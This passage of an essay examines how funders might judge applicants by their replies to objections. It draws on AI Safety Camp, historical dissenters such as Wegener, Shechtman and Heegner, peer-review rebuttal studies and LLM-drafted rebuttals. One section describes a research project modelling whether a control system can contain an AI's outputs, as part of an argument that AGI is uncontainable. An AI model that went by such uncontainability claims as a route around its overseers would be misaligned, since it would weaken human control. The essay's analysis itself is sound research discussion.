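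The 2024 appeal succeeded. *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports that the ninth edition had 159 participants, the most so far, and only two staff, and that donations were just enough to pay them for another edition. The organisers had estimated that a minimal camp would cost $58,000, or about $365 per participant at that size. AI Safety Camp asked the public for money again for the 11th edition. It said that its alumni had founded ten organisations, and it quoted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who said he would start there if he were going to back a programme of this kind. In January 2025 that appeal had raised about $6,000 and needed $15,000 by 1 February.

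### Putting the argument into mathematics

Landry's argument has had its own funding. According to Ellen, Landry received $170,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds projects concerned with humanity's long-term survival. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a plan for a camp project, says that two grants from the same fund supported the group's work. The group wanted to turn part of the argument into a theorem that outsiders could check, and acknowledged that no such theorem existed yet. Anders Sandberg, known for his research at Oxford on risks to humanity's future, joined after about eight hours of conversation.

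Ellen later asked why Sandberg would work with Landry if Landry was a crank. Sandberg's interest is some evidence that the argument contains an idea worth examining, but a person can build a model to test a claim without believing it.

The model takes its name from hash functions, which scramble an input so thoroughly that changing one character changes the whole output. Usually the only way to find out a hash function's output is to run it. Sandberg proposed representing the AI and its control system as simple functions of this kind, varying their complexity and how much they scramble information, and working out when the control system can still keep the AI's output within the desired range.

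Suppose one in every 1,000 actions is lethal and nothing distinguishes it beforehand. An AI that takes 5,000 actions then has less than a 1% chance of avoiding all the lethal ones. If a quick test catches all but one in 10,000 of the lethal actions, the risk over the same 5,000 actions falls to about 0.05%. A theorem could establish how good such a test can be in the model, but readers would still have to decide whether the effects of a real AI are as hard to sort as the output of a hash function. The critic who had tried Landry's book expected the theorem to be correct but only slightly relevant to AI, because its assumptions would be too strong.

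The plan promised at least one draft paper by April 2024. The following winter, Ellen said that Sandberg and two mathematicians were working on the model. Ellen told Habryka it would be interesting to see how he responded once a core part of the argument was in mathematical form.

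## Whether the test penalizes dissenters who are right

Suppose Landry's argument turns out to be correct. Donors who avoided AI Safety Camp because Ellen wouldn't give the argument up would then have punished him for keeping a true claim. Someone could object to the whole practice of judging applicants by their replies on similar grounds:

1. People with correct theories sometimes defend them stubbornly.
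2. The first objections to a correct theory are often wrong.
3. A test that rewards concessions counts against anyone who is stubborn, and against anyone who has met a bad objection and refuses to give in to it.

The test would therefore reject some dissenters for behaviour that goes naturally with being right.

Semmelweis's case supports the first premise. Alfred Wegener, Dan Shechtman and Kurt Heegner were also right when leading experts thought they were wrong, but they faced very different objections and responded to them in very different ways.

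### Wegener on continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the two continents share rock formations and fossils of animals and plants that could hardly have crossed an ocean. Most geologists thought these species had crossed on land bridges that later sank. Wegener gave a reasoned and correct reply. Continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on the denser material below, so a land bridge couldn't have sunk.

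Wegener did worse on the question of what moved the continents. He suggested that the Earth's rotation pushed them slightly towards the equator and that the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon also moved them. In the 1920s the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak, and argued that the ocean floor was too strong for a continent to plough through. Jeffreys was right on both points. Wegener partly conceded in the 1929 edition of his book, where he admitted that drift theory had not yet found its Newton and considered currents in the hot rock below the crust as another possible cause. But he maintained that the evidence for movement didn't depend on knowing the cause. He also cited measurements that put Greenland's movement away from Europe at about 36 metres a year, when the true figure is a few centimetres at most.

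Wegener died in 1930. Most geologists did not accept that continents move until the 1960s, after surveys of the sea floor indicated that new crust forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. The continents ride on moving plates and don't plough through the ocean floor. Wegener's critics had therefore found a real fault in a theory whose central claim was true. He was right to concede on the cause while maintaining that the continents had moved.

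### Shechtman and Pauling on quasicrystals

On 8 April 1982, Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist visiting the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), was examining a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese with an electron microscope. The alloy produced a pattern of spots that looked the same after every tenth of a turn. Textbooks defined a crystal as a solid whose atoms repeat at regular intervals, and no such arrangement can have that symmetry, much as regular pentagons can't tile a floor without gaps.

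The obvious explanation was *twinning*, in which ordinary crystals grow together at different angles and imitate a forbidden symmetry. According to NIST's *The Nobel Moment*, Shechtman spent the afternoon looking for twins and found none. His colleague John Cahn at first told him to go away, saying these were obviously twins. Cahn (2001) explains in *Quasicrystals* that the data ruled out twinning because each twin would have produced rows of evenly spaced spots, and the pattern had none. Another possibility was an ordinary crystal with a very large repeating unit. Cahn and his colleagues tried units up to 2.5 nanometres across, and none fitted.

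The discoverers had tested both of the main objections before they published in November 1984. The Technion, Shechtman's university, quotes him as saying he had been afraid to publish alone "in case it turned out to be nonsense".

Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, then combined the two objections. In 1985 he proposed twinned crystals with a repeating unit of 2.67 nanometres, slightly larger than any that Cahn's group had tried, and put the chance that this unit was wrong at 1 in 10,000. Cahn points out that this unit couldn't account for the single-crystal pattern in the original paper. Within a few years Pauling had switched to a unit with 820 atoms instead of 1,168, and in *Additional evidence from x-ray powder diffraction patterns*, Pauling (1988) allowed for either 820 or 1,012. According to *The Equivalence Between Unit-Cell Twinning and Tiling in Icosahedral Quasicrystals*,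 the experiments of the time seemed to support his idea, but nobody ever detected the boundaries between the twins. Pauling also escalated his attacks, telling a large conference that there were no quasi-crystals, "only quasi-scientists", as Shechtman (2013) recalls in *Quasi-Periodic Crystals*.

The International Union of Crystallography had a more useful objection. Its members trusted X-rays more than electron microscopes and wouldn't accept the discovery without X-ray data, which required much larger crystals that took about three years to grow. In 1987 Shechtman presented X-ray patterns from France and Japan, and by his account the crystallographers were receptive. The union later changed its definition of a crystal, and Shechtman won a Nobel prize in 2011. Pauling died in 1994 without accepting quasicrystals.

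A reviewer who judged both men by their replies would have preferred Shechtman, who met the union's demand, to Pauling, who kept claiming that the crystals were twinned and changed the structure he proposed for them. Reputation would have favoured Pauling. A test based on replies can therefore be fairer to a dissenter like Shechtman than the alternatives, but only if it gives credit for a good defence as well as for a concession.

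### Heegner on the class number problem

A whole number can be split into primes in only one way. This can fail in number systems that include the square root of a negative number. In the system that includes √−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be split further. In 1801 Carl Friedrich Gauss surmised, in effect, that the split is always unique in only nine systems of this kind. By 1934 mathematicians had proved that there could be at most one more.

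*Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (Heegner, 1952) claimed to rule out a tenth imaginary quadratic field with class number one. Heegner was 58, had worked for years in electronics, and never held a university post (Patterson, *The life of Kurt Heegner*). The mathematician who reviewed the paper in 1954 wrote that he couldn't understand the proofs in several places. *Heegner Points* (Birch, 2004) describes the paper's style as "amateurish and rather mystical" and says nobody tried very hard to understand it.

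People came to believe that Heegner's proof had a gap because it relied on an unproved conjecture by the nineteenth-century mathematician Heinrich Weber. Stark (2007) reports in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems* that a 1963 conference reaffirmed the view that Heegner was wrong. He says the claim about Weber's conjecture was "absolutely false" because Heegner used the conjecture only in other parts of the paper. Heegner died in 1965. Soon afterwards Stark and Alan Baker each solved the problem, and other mathematicians finally read Heegner's proof closely. By the end of 1967 Birch had decided that it was right.

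Patterson, who wrote a second review of *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* in 2011, thinks some of the scepticism was justified. Heegner only hinted at some of his proofs and relied on older work that contained mistakes. But Patterson also suspects that leading German mathematicians would have made more effort for an established colleague.

Neither Birch's history nor Schappacher (2008), in *Haben Laien heute in der Mathematik eine Chance?* ("Do laypeople have a chance in mathematics today?"), mentions any reply from Heegner after 1952. He had been seriously ill around 1950 and was living in poverty. Schappacher's lecture does describe how Heegner had dealt with an editor twenty years earlier. In 1929 he sent a paper to Helmut Hasse and asked who the referee was. Hasse demanded a revision but still didn't want to publish the paper after receiving it. Heegner protested and had to revise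 again, and another mathematician spent part of Christmas 1930 helping him. The paper appeared in 1932. Schappacher calls it Heegner's only publication in which his own motivation is unrecognisable, and says he never really used the modern algebra he had learned for it.

Hasse was also helping Otto Grün, an amateur who had been working on Fermat's Last Theorem. He steered Grün towards group theory, where Grün proved some influential theorems. Taking an expert's advice worked well for Grün, whereas Heegner did his most important work after going back to his own methods.

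### How the first two premises fare

Shechtman answered his critics. Wegener answered some of his and conceded one important point. Heegner revised under protest when he was younger, but these accounts contain no record that he defended his best paper, so he is an example of neglect more than of stubbornness.

The first premise is therefore true, but in a weaker sense than people who cite these cases usually intend. Wegener and Shechtman kept their central claims for years, but neither gave the same answer to every objection, as the rigid applicant does. The second premise is only partly true. The objection to Heegner was false, Shechtman's critics proposed a reasonable explanation that his group had already tested, and Wegener's critics were right about the forces. None of these objections refuted the central claim, but an applicant in Wegener's position who dismissed every objection as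 a mistake would have missed a valid one.

A reviewer also can't work out from cases like these how often stubborn applicants are right. Ten vindicated dissenters might have come from a group of 20 stubborn people, half of whom were right, or from a group of 10,000, of whom only one in a thousand was. Historians seldom write about the ones who were wrong. Schappacher mentions the uncounted amateurs who tried to win a prize offered in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The academy in Göttingen that administered the prize registered 621 attempts in the first year, and all of them failed.

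Some people who were right are missing from the lists too. A professor told Shechtman about a former student who had seen the same diffraction pattern earlier but kept quiet, because reporting it would have meant two more years of research. Other people were right and met little resistance. Shechtman compares his own discovery with two others from the mid-1980s, football-shaped carbon molecules and materials that superconduct at unexpectedly high temperatures. Both won Nobel prizes, and he says neither caused any controversy. So we also can't tell from the famous cases how often people with correct theories need to be stubborn.

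Shechtman himself advises scientists to hold on to a surprising finding like a Rottweiler until they have analysed it, but he adds that "in most cases, it will be an artifact". A scientist can follow this advice and still accept that the finding is an artifact if the analysis shows it.

### Why a scientific community may need stubborn people

Some philosophers have defended stubbornness with an argument that holds even if most stubborn people are wrong. Karl Popper, best known for arguing that scientists should try to refute their theories, also thought they shouldn't give them up too easily. Paul Feyerabend recommended a similar tenacity, but also wanted scientists to develop rival theories.

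In 1990 Philip Kitcher described the problem as one of dividing labour. Suppose ten scientists can choose between two methods. If all ten use the more promising method, they have a 60% chance of success. If two of them switch, the remaining eight have a 55% chance, and the two have a 20% chance with the second method. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one group succeeds rises to 64%. But scientists who simply want to use the best method will all choose the first. Kitcher pointed out that less noble motives, such as wanting credit for a discovery, could lead some of them to choose the second. A stubborn belief in the second method would have the same effect.

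In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) modelled how a community can lose a good theory. The community can be pictured as doctors choosing between two treatments. Each doctor starts with an opinion about how often each treatment works, and gives a batch of patients the one she thinks is better. She then uses her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with to revise her opinions by Bayes' rule, and chooses again. This repeats many times.

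No doctor in the model uses a treatment she considers worse. If the better treatment happens to produce bad results early on and everyone hears about them, all the doctors may abandon it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman found two ways to prevent this. If doctors have fewer contacts, some won't hear about the bad results and will keep using the treatment, and their later results can bring the others back. If some doctors start with very strong opinions, a few bad results won't change what they do. But when Zollman combined few contacts with strong opinions, the doctors stayed divided indefinitely. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) had already found that the communities more likely to reach the right answer were also slower.

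His historical example was stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and were right. If a few researchers had stubbornly kept working on the idea in the 1950s, the field might have accepted it decades earlier.

The benefit of strong opinions is less general than this suggests. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) varied the number of scientists, the amount of data each collects and the difference between the theories. Having fewer contacts helped only in a narrow range of especially hard problems, with few scientists, little data or almost equally good theories. They concluded that reducing communication is "a robustly poor recommendation" for real scientists. They tested fewer contacts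 rather than strong opinions, but both protect a theory from the same kind of bad luck. That bad luck is less likely to mislead anyone when the data are plentiful and the better theory is clearly better.

Alignment theory may well fall within the narrow range, since it has few researchers and hardly any decisive data. Still, *Let's not agree to disagree*, another simulation study, argues that communities can get at least some of the benefits of stubbornness in ways that have fewer drawbacks. It also finds that stubbornness, if it is valuable, still involves being willing to change one's mind.

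### Whether a funder should back a particular stubborn applicant

A community might benefit from having some stubborn members, but that doesn't give a funder a reason to support a particular stubborn applicant. The strongly opinionated doctor in Zollman's model keeps treating patients, reports what happened and changes her mind once enough results have come in, which makes her firm rather than rigid in the terms used here. The rigid applicant who says that his framework works at a deeper level gives others nothing comparable to learn from.

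The community also benefits from investigating different theories, not from the temperament of the investigators. A funder who wants a neglected idea investigated can pay someone who doubts it, much as Sandberg can model Landry's argument without believing it. If 40 people are already defending versions of a theory without pay, a grant to one of them adds little variety.

The argument is stronger when the applicant is the only person working on a plausible idea and will stop without the money. A funder then has a reason to accept a lower chance of success than usual, because if it rejects the applicant, nobody will find out whether the idea is right. This reason is stronger if other funders would reject the applicant too. Cahn says that many crystallographers around the world took up quasicrystals, but those in the United States mostly avoided them, largely because of Pauling's influence.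 The subject survived because crystallographers elsewhere made up their own minds. If every funder in a small field ran the same test on replies, an applicant who failed it with one funder would fail it with all of them.

### Three funding rules compared

The third premise of the unfairness argument applies only to a test that rewards nothing but concessions. The 1,000 invented proposals used earlier, 50 of them sound, show how much this matters. Under the last of the three rules below, reviewers also fund defenders who pass a *content test*, meaning that their reply addresses the objection with reasons that hold up to a closer reading. Suppose that 16 of the 20 defenders with sound proposals pass, and 57 of the 285 with unsound ones.

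| Who gets funded | Grants | Sound proposals funded (of 50) | Share of grants that are sound | Cost per sound proposal at $40,000 a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updaters only | 210 | 20 | 9.5% | $420,000 |
| Updaters and all defenders | 515 | 40 | 7.8% | $515,000 |
| Updaters, and defenders who pass the content test | 283 | 36 | 12.7% | about $314,000 |

Funding only updaters loses 30 of the 50 sound proposals, as the unfairness argument predicts. Also funding every defender recovers 20 of them but adds 285 unsound proposals. Also funding only the defenders who pass the content test takes 73 more grants and adds 16 sound proposals, at $182,500 per additional sound proposal. Funding the defenders who fail the test would take another 232 grants and add only four sound proposals, at $2.32 million each.

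Reading 305 defences for two hours each would cost $61,000 at $100 an hour, or about one and a half grants. The result depends on how well reviewers apply the content test. If they still passed 16 of the sound defenders but also passed more than 152 of the 285 unsound ones, the share of sound grants would be lower than if the funder had ignored defenders altogether.

Most funders can't afford hundreds of grants, so suppose one can afford 105. If it chose at random from all 1,000 proposals, it would fund about five sound ones. If it chose at random from the updaters, it would fund ten sound ones, and adding the defenders who passed the content test to the pool would raise that to about 13. Even the crudest test, which funds only updaters, therefore doubles the chances of outsiders with sound proposals as a group. But it gives no chance to the 30 of them who didn't update, each of whom would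 have had about a one in ten chance in a lottery. The unfairness argument is right about those 30, even though a lottery would fund fewer sound proposals.

The content test still leaves out the ten sound applicants who ignored the objection or escalated, along with four defenders whose replies failed. Heegner would have been among the ten, since he apparently sent no reply. To see that he was right, someone who knew Weber's work would have had to read the proof itself.

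### Applicants whose manner counts against them

Applicants who aren't native English speakers may do badly on the test even when they are neither stubborn nor wrong. In a 2023 survey of 908 environmental scientists, *The Manifold Costs of Being a Non-Native English Speaker in Science*, Tatsuya Amano and colleagues found that non-native speakers reported having papers rejected over their English about two and a half times as often as native speakers did. The finding concerns journals, not grants, but a reply to an objection may be harder to write than a paper, because the applicant has to understand exactly what the reviewer meant and often has to answer quickly. On a video call, she may concede a point because she can't find the words to dispute it. If she uses a language model to improve her written English, a reviewer may suspect that her arguments came from the model too.

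Unfamiliar vocabulary can cause similar trouble within a single language. Heegner wrote sophisticated German full of terms that were already going out of use, and Patterson notes that mathematicians elsewhere therefore depended on German colleagues to assess him. Schappacher thinks outsiders usually express their ideas in a dated or unusual way. A reviewer who doesn't recognise that an applicant has answered an objection will conclude that the applicant ignored it.

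The test can also penalize a blunt manner. An applicant from a field where people argue bluntly may write "this objection is simply false" and then explain why. That reply is a defence and should count slightly in her favour, but a reviewer who mistakes it for escalation will count it heavily against her.

People who have been treated with contempt before may also be guarded. Shechtman's group leader called him a disgrace and asked him to leave the group. An applicant with that history might ask who the reviewer is, as Heegner did, or demand that everything be in writing. A reviewer can learn very little about the theory from this behavior, because people with bad theories have usually been treated with contempt too.

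Funders could remove some of these disadvantages with little effort. They could send objections in writing, give applicants a week to reply, accept replies in their own language, and say plainly that a good argument for keeping the claim counts as much as a revision.

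## How well evaluators judge replies

A content test helps a funder only if the funder's reviewers can tell good reasons from bad ones. Most of the evidence on how people judge replies comes from computer science conferences, where authors can answer reviews of their paper with a *rebuttal* before the organisers decide whether to accept it. Reviewers may change their scores after reading the rebuttal, so anyone with both sets of scores can see which replies came before a change.

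A reply can change a score without revealing whether the work is good. If reviewers raised their scores equally often for sound and unsound papers, a raised score would be no evidence that a paper is sound. To find out whether replies reveal quality, researchers would need a separate measure of it, such as whether later work confirmed the results.

### What predicts a change of score

In *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement* (2026), Louis, Vanleke and colleagues studied 73,000 pairs of scores from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each pair is one reviewer's scores for one paper before and after the rebuttal.

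A language model read each review with the score removed and guessed the score. Reviewers later raised their scores in 8.3% of cases where the text sounded harsher than the real score, and in 31.9% of cases where it sounded kinder. Some reviewers were apparently close to giving a higher score before the author replied.

Louis and colleagues then took 6,705 cases in which authors and reviewers had engaged with each other, and tried to predict which scores would move. They measured accuracy by the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen review whose score moved above a randomly chosen one whose score didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Predictions based only on the initial reviews had an AUC of 0.747. Adding information from the exchange raised it to 0.804, which means only about six more pairs in every hundred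 were ranked correctly.

That figure may understate how much replies matter, because the initial review predicts the change in score partly by predicting how good the reply will be. Applicants can easily write a good reply to a reviewer who asks for one missing comparison, but doing so is nearly impossible when the reviewer calls the whole idea pointless.

Louis and colleagues used one model to list 44 features of the exchanges and another, which wasn't shown the outcomes, to check for them. After a strict correction for testing so many features at once, 23 still predicted score changes with a different model and a different year. Most of those 23 were ways for a reply to fail, so reviewers seem to react more consistently to bad replies than to good ones.

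*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) shows in more detail what those failures might look like. It covers the same two years of ICLR, so its results aren't independent confirmation. Reviewers left 81% of scores unchanged in 2024 and 75% in 2025, and lowered about 1%. Kargaran and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in each rebuttal for a sample of 4,000 papers, then calculated which features went with a change in score. In the table of selected results, a positive number means a raised score was more likely, and the last column shows how much the estimate varied over ten runs.

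| Feature | Association with a raised score | Variation (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's own first score | −1.01 | 0.03 |
| Average first score from the other reviewers | +0.55 | 0.01 |
| Vague or generic defence | −0.29 | 0.15 |
| Clarification backed by evidence | +0.23 | 0.10 |
| Bare agreement or disagreement | +0.19 | 0.09 |
| Evasive stance | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Promise of future work | +0.09 | 0.08 |

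Reviewers were most likely to raise their scores when they had started low and the other reviewers had scored the paper higher. These were the two strongest predictors, and authors control neither. Among the tactics used in replies, evidence helped and vagueness hurt. Replies that agreed or disagreed without giving reasons did nearly as well as replies with evidence, but that estimate is shaky, and the category doesn't separate agreement from disagreement. If agreement alone is what helped, reviewers were rewarding verbal concessions that left the work unchanged.

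Effort may sway reviewers too. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that faster and longer replies were associated with acceptance for papers with low or borderline scores, but not for high-scoring ones. Kargaran and colleagues, however, found that the earliest first replies did worse than those sent in the middle of the rebuttal period.

An experiment at ICLR 2025 gives some reason to doubt that length itself persuades anyone. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, by Zou and Thakkar, reports that the organisers randomly chose about half the reviews and offered their writers a language model's suggestions for making them clearer. Authors answered those reviews with rebuttals 48 words longer on average, but the acceptance rates of the two groups didn't differ significantly. The test is weak, because 48 words is not much and the reviews had changed as well.

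### How many decisions depend on a reply

*Rebutting Rebuttals*, in Communications of the ACM, is an earlier and more sceptical analysis. Its main example is the 2018 meeting of ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, where authors sent rebuttals for 1,197 of the 1,545 papers. Reviewers changed 493 scores, raising 245 and lowering 248. They also changed 8% of their scores for papers without a rebuttal, so changes that followed a rebuttal may have had other causes.

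The analysis counted a rebuttal as effective only if the paper was accepted, its average score rose, no reviewer lowered a score, no favourable review arrived late, and at least one reviewer raised their score away from the earlier average. Only 24 rebuttals qualified. The conference would probably have accepted eight or nine of those papers anyway, and the remaining 15 or 16 were about 1% of submissions. Similar calculations for four other conferences mostly gave 3% to 4%.

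The last condition seems too strict. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 5, 5 and 2, and the author's answer to the third reviewer's objection persuades him to raise his score to 5. Because his score moved towards the others, the analysis counts the change as conformity. The condition excluded 64 papers at ACL. Restoring all of them would bring the total to 88, or 5.7% of submissions, although some of those would have been accepted without a reply.

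Kargaran and colleagues found a much higher figure. Nearly 20% of the ICLR papers ranked in the top 30% by score before the rebuttal period had dropped out of that group afterwards. This counts every change in the period, whatever caused it. Many changes came within an hour of the reviews' release, when reviewers could first read each other's opinions and few authors could have written a considered answer. Disagreement between reviewers also fell by 9% to 10% over the whole period.

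The estimates agree better about where replies matter, which is near the borderline. The most common score change at ICLR was from 5 to 6, where 6 was just above the line. In another set of reviews, *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) found that 65.6% of half-point changes crossed a boundary that could affect the recommendation. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) concludes that a rebuttal helps mainly when the author can clear up a concern, correct it or answer it with evidence. An outsider with a conceptual proposal often starts well below the borderline and has no new data to offer.

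### Whether reviewers are too attached to their first opinion

Authors often complain that reviewers won't change their minds. This resembles what psychologists call *anchoring*, a bias in which people adjust too little from a starting estimate. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tested for anchoring by having 108 researchers in computer science and related fields each review the same invented paper.

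The control group saw an animated graph in which the paper's method improved a score from 2.21 to 2.63. The other group saw a frozen frame that showed an improvement to only 2.23. After the reviewers in this second group had finished their reviews, the experimenters told them that a technical fault had stopped the animation, showed them the full graph and let them revise their scores. With this explanation, the reviewers had no reason to punish the authors for a mistake.

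The frozen graph had lowered the scores, most clearly for the paper's evaluation. After the correction, the scores were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. A randomly chosen control score had about an even chance of being higher than a randomly chosen revised one. With 108 people, the experiment could have missed a small bias, but these reviewers do not seem to have clung to their first opinion once they saw it was based on a mistake.

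The correction in this experiment was unmistakable, whereas most replies are arguments that a reviewer can reasonably doubt. The corrigibility applicant can't answer her reviewer by showing the rest of a graph. She can only explain why Definition 3 covers successor systems. A reviewer who isn't persuaded may be anchored or may have found her explanation poor, and we can't tell which from score changes alone.

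Reviewers can also change their ratings too readily. In an experiment reported in Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, 47.1% of reviewers changed their rating after seeing scores attributed to other reviewers. Those scores were fictitious, according to Liu and colleagues. In a control group that could revise its ratings but saw no other scores, nobody did. Very highly cited reviewers changed their ratings 24% less often than the rest. A grantmaker who reads a colleague's verdict alongside the applicant's reply may therefore attribute a change of mind to the reply when the colleague's verdict caused it.

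### ICLR 2026

Midway through the discussion period for its 2026 meeting, ICLR had to undo all effects of replies on scores. Someone had exploited a flaw in OpenReview, its reviewing website, and published the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs (the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision) for a large share of the submissions. ICLR reports that it immediately began hearing of attempted collusion, threats and harassment, and that reviewers felt pressured to change their scores.

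The flaw had existed since the rebuttal period began three weeks earlier, so any score change since then was suspect. The organisers reset every score to its value before the rebuttals, stopped the discussion and assigned a new area chair to each paper. The new chairs read the exchanges and judged how they would probably have ended. ICLR investigated the reported cases, many of which involved people outside its community. It banned the offenders within its community and rejected their papers.

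A threat can raise a reviewer's score as effectively as a good argument, and the scores alone don't show which one the reviewer responded to. Public forums such as Manifund also reveal who raised an objection, so an angry applicant knows whom to pressure.

ICLR accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of all valid submissions, and the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years. This doesn't show that rebuttals make no difference, because the new chairs still read them and lacked only the reviewers' reactions. Many decisions about individual papers could also have been different even though the overall pattern was similar.

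### How research funders use replies

Research funders differ on whether applicants may change a proposal when they reply to criticism. The William T. Grant Foundation invites a select group of applicants to answer comments and offer changes, and tells them that their responses play an important role in who gets funded. UKRI's *Principal investigator response*, guidance from Britain's main public research funder, let applicants correct errors and answer queries but told them not to change the proposal. The corrigibility applicant could narrow her theorem in a reply to the foundation. Under the UKRI guidance she could only defend it or admit that it was wrong, so a panel would learn little from her not revising it.

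Coveney, Herbert and colleagues (2017), in *'Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?'*, interviewed 16 people, most of them senior academics, who had taken part in two trial panels for medical research in Australia. Most thought a rebuttal rarely changed the outcome. One member gave the most weight to the summary by the panel's spokesperson for each proposal, and another said panels usually discarded outside reviews that contradicted the spokesperson. A good reply to an outside reviewer may therefore achieve nothing if the spokesperson has a different objection.

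In the United States, applicants to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) can revise a rejected proposal and resubmit it. *Downstream funding success of early career researchers for resubmitted versus new applications* followed first-time applicants for an R01, the standard NIH grant for a research project. Among those whose proposals the review panel had discussed, 81% resubmitted, and these resubmitters were much more likely to win an R01 within three or five years than those who submitted something new. The advantage was smaller among people whose proposals the panel hadn't discussed. Resubmitters may have done better because they revised well, or because they had encouraging reviews and knew the proposal was nearly good enough.

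*When Is Improvement Not?* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2023) describes as familiar the story of an applicant who revises a proposal to address every concern, sometimes with new experiments, and then gets a worse score. Chance could explain some of these cases. If scores depend partly on luck, a proposal that narrowly missed funding was probably a little lucky the first time, and on average it will be less lucky the second time. A reviewer who sees the lower score might wrongly infer that the applicant handled the criticism badly.

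Applicants also receive coaching on how to respond. *Ten Simple Rules for Getting Grants* tells them not to be defensive, to explain exactly how they fixed each problem, and to "never argue with the validity of the prior review". This is probably good advice for getting a grant, but an applicant who follows it will concede to bad objections as readily as to good ones, so her concessions don't show the reviewer whether she thinks the objections are right.

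*Science policies*, an article by evolutionary biologists, argues that a well-run rebuttal system can improve the quality of the research that agencies fund, especially its design. That may be right, but it is the biologists' opinion, not a measured result. None of these grant studies links an applicant's reply to the quality of the research that followed. The NIH study comes closest, but it measures further funding, which depends on panels much like the first one.

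The conference studies have the same gap. Even *How Effective is Your Rebuttal?*, which uses ICLR data to try to identify what causes a rebuttal to succeed, measures success by the change in rating. The studies here therefore provide no measured values for the likelihood ratios in the earlier invented example, such as 2 for updating. A funder could start measuring them by recording replies before making its decisions and having experts judge the finished work years later without seeing the replies. It would also have to fund some applicants who replied badly, to see how their work turned out.

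### Whether confidence persuades

The corrigibility applicant could introduce the same argument with "the theorem clearly covers this case" or "I think the theorem covers this case". Experiments outside research funding suggest that the first version would often sound more credible but would also carry a risk.

In 2007 Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues published two experiments on how people judge witnesses. People generally find confident witnesses more credible. But when a witness turned out to be wrong about something, the error hurt their credibility more if they had been confident about it, and a less confident witness could then seem more credible than a confident one. The participants apparently used confidence as a sign of accuracy until they had better evidence.

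A reviewer of a conceptual proposal may never have better evidence to go on than the applicant's confidence. If he can't check any of her claims, he can't find out when she is confident but wrong, and he will keep counting her confidence in her favour. The witness experiments suggest that even one claim he can check might help, especially if she has said how sure she is of it.

Smooth delivery can mislead people about content as well. In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students a short video lesson. Some saw an instructor who spoke fluently and looked at the camera, while others saw her deliver the same script haltingly from notes. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more of it, but they didn't. A grantmaker who feels after a video call that he finally understands the theory could test this by trying to explain it to a colleague.

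Neither experiment involved experts judging research, and experts might be harder to sway. But manner does seem to matter at conferences. According to Communications of the ACM, earlier research on the ACL reviews found that impoliteness could harm a paper's final score, and that successful rebuttals more often pointed to specific places in the paper. This second finding is reassuring because a reviewer can look up those places. Interviews let a panel probe a vague answer, but *Science policies* warns that they may favour extroverts and introduce gender or ethnic bias.

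### Replies drafted by language models

Several research groups have built systems that write rebuttals. In *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe one that splits a review into separate concerns, finds relevant passages in the paper, chooses a line of argument for each concern and writes the reply. They report that it chose the most feasible line over 98% of the time and outperformed the average human author, using a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

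*Dancing in Chains* (2026) treats the rebuttal as persuasion. Its system infers what the reviewer believes and wants, picks a strategy to suit, and then writes a response based on the evidence. On automatic measures, it scored 18.3% higher than the model it was built from, and human judges also preferred it to leading commercial models.

These results show that a machine can write what people consider a good rebuttal, but not that the rebuttal would change the mind of a reviewer who had spent hours on the paper. It is easier to score well with automatic judges, or to be preferred over another reply, than to get a reviewer to raise a rating. Still, a system that adapts its argument to the reviewer could easily mislead someone who judges applicants' character by their replies. It could answer the objection about successor systems by restating it fairly, conceding a harmless point and offering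 to withdraw the theorem if anyone finds a counterexample, even if the applicant understood none of this.

Other work suggests where the author's knowledge might still show. Khatri and Patwardhan (2026), in *Defend*, found that language models used on their own often struggled to refute specific criticisms and to stay accurate. Replies were more accurate and their refutations stronger when an author guided the reasoning. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) warns that models trained to write rebuttals directly often invent experimental results. A reviewer who finds an invented result can conclude that the author either didn't read the reply carefully or didn't mind.

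ICLR found similar carelessness in the papers submitted in 2026. It used software to search them for references to publications that don't exist. The software made many mistakes, so at least three people checked each flagged paper, and ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed case. This caught authors who hadn't checked their own text, without anyone having to prove that a model had written it.

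Both signs are likely to become less reliable. Khatri and Patwardhan's tool needs only minimal guidance from the author, so even a precise refutation may reflect only a few minutes of the author's thought, and better models may need no guidance at all. None of these four studies tested whether reviewers can still tell a knowledgeable author from one who pasted in a model's answer. The closest evidence is the research on freelance cover letters, which found that the letters became much less informative once a model could write them.

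Replies are harder to judge when the proposal is conceptual. If a machine invents an experiment, a reviewer can ask for the data, but if it invents a reading of Definition 3 that happens to cover successor systems, the reviewer has to work out whether the definition supports that reading and whether the proof still works.

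## How much weight to give replies in a funding decision

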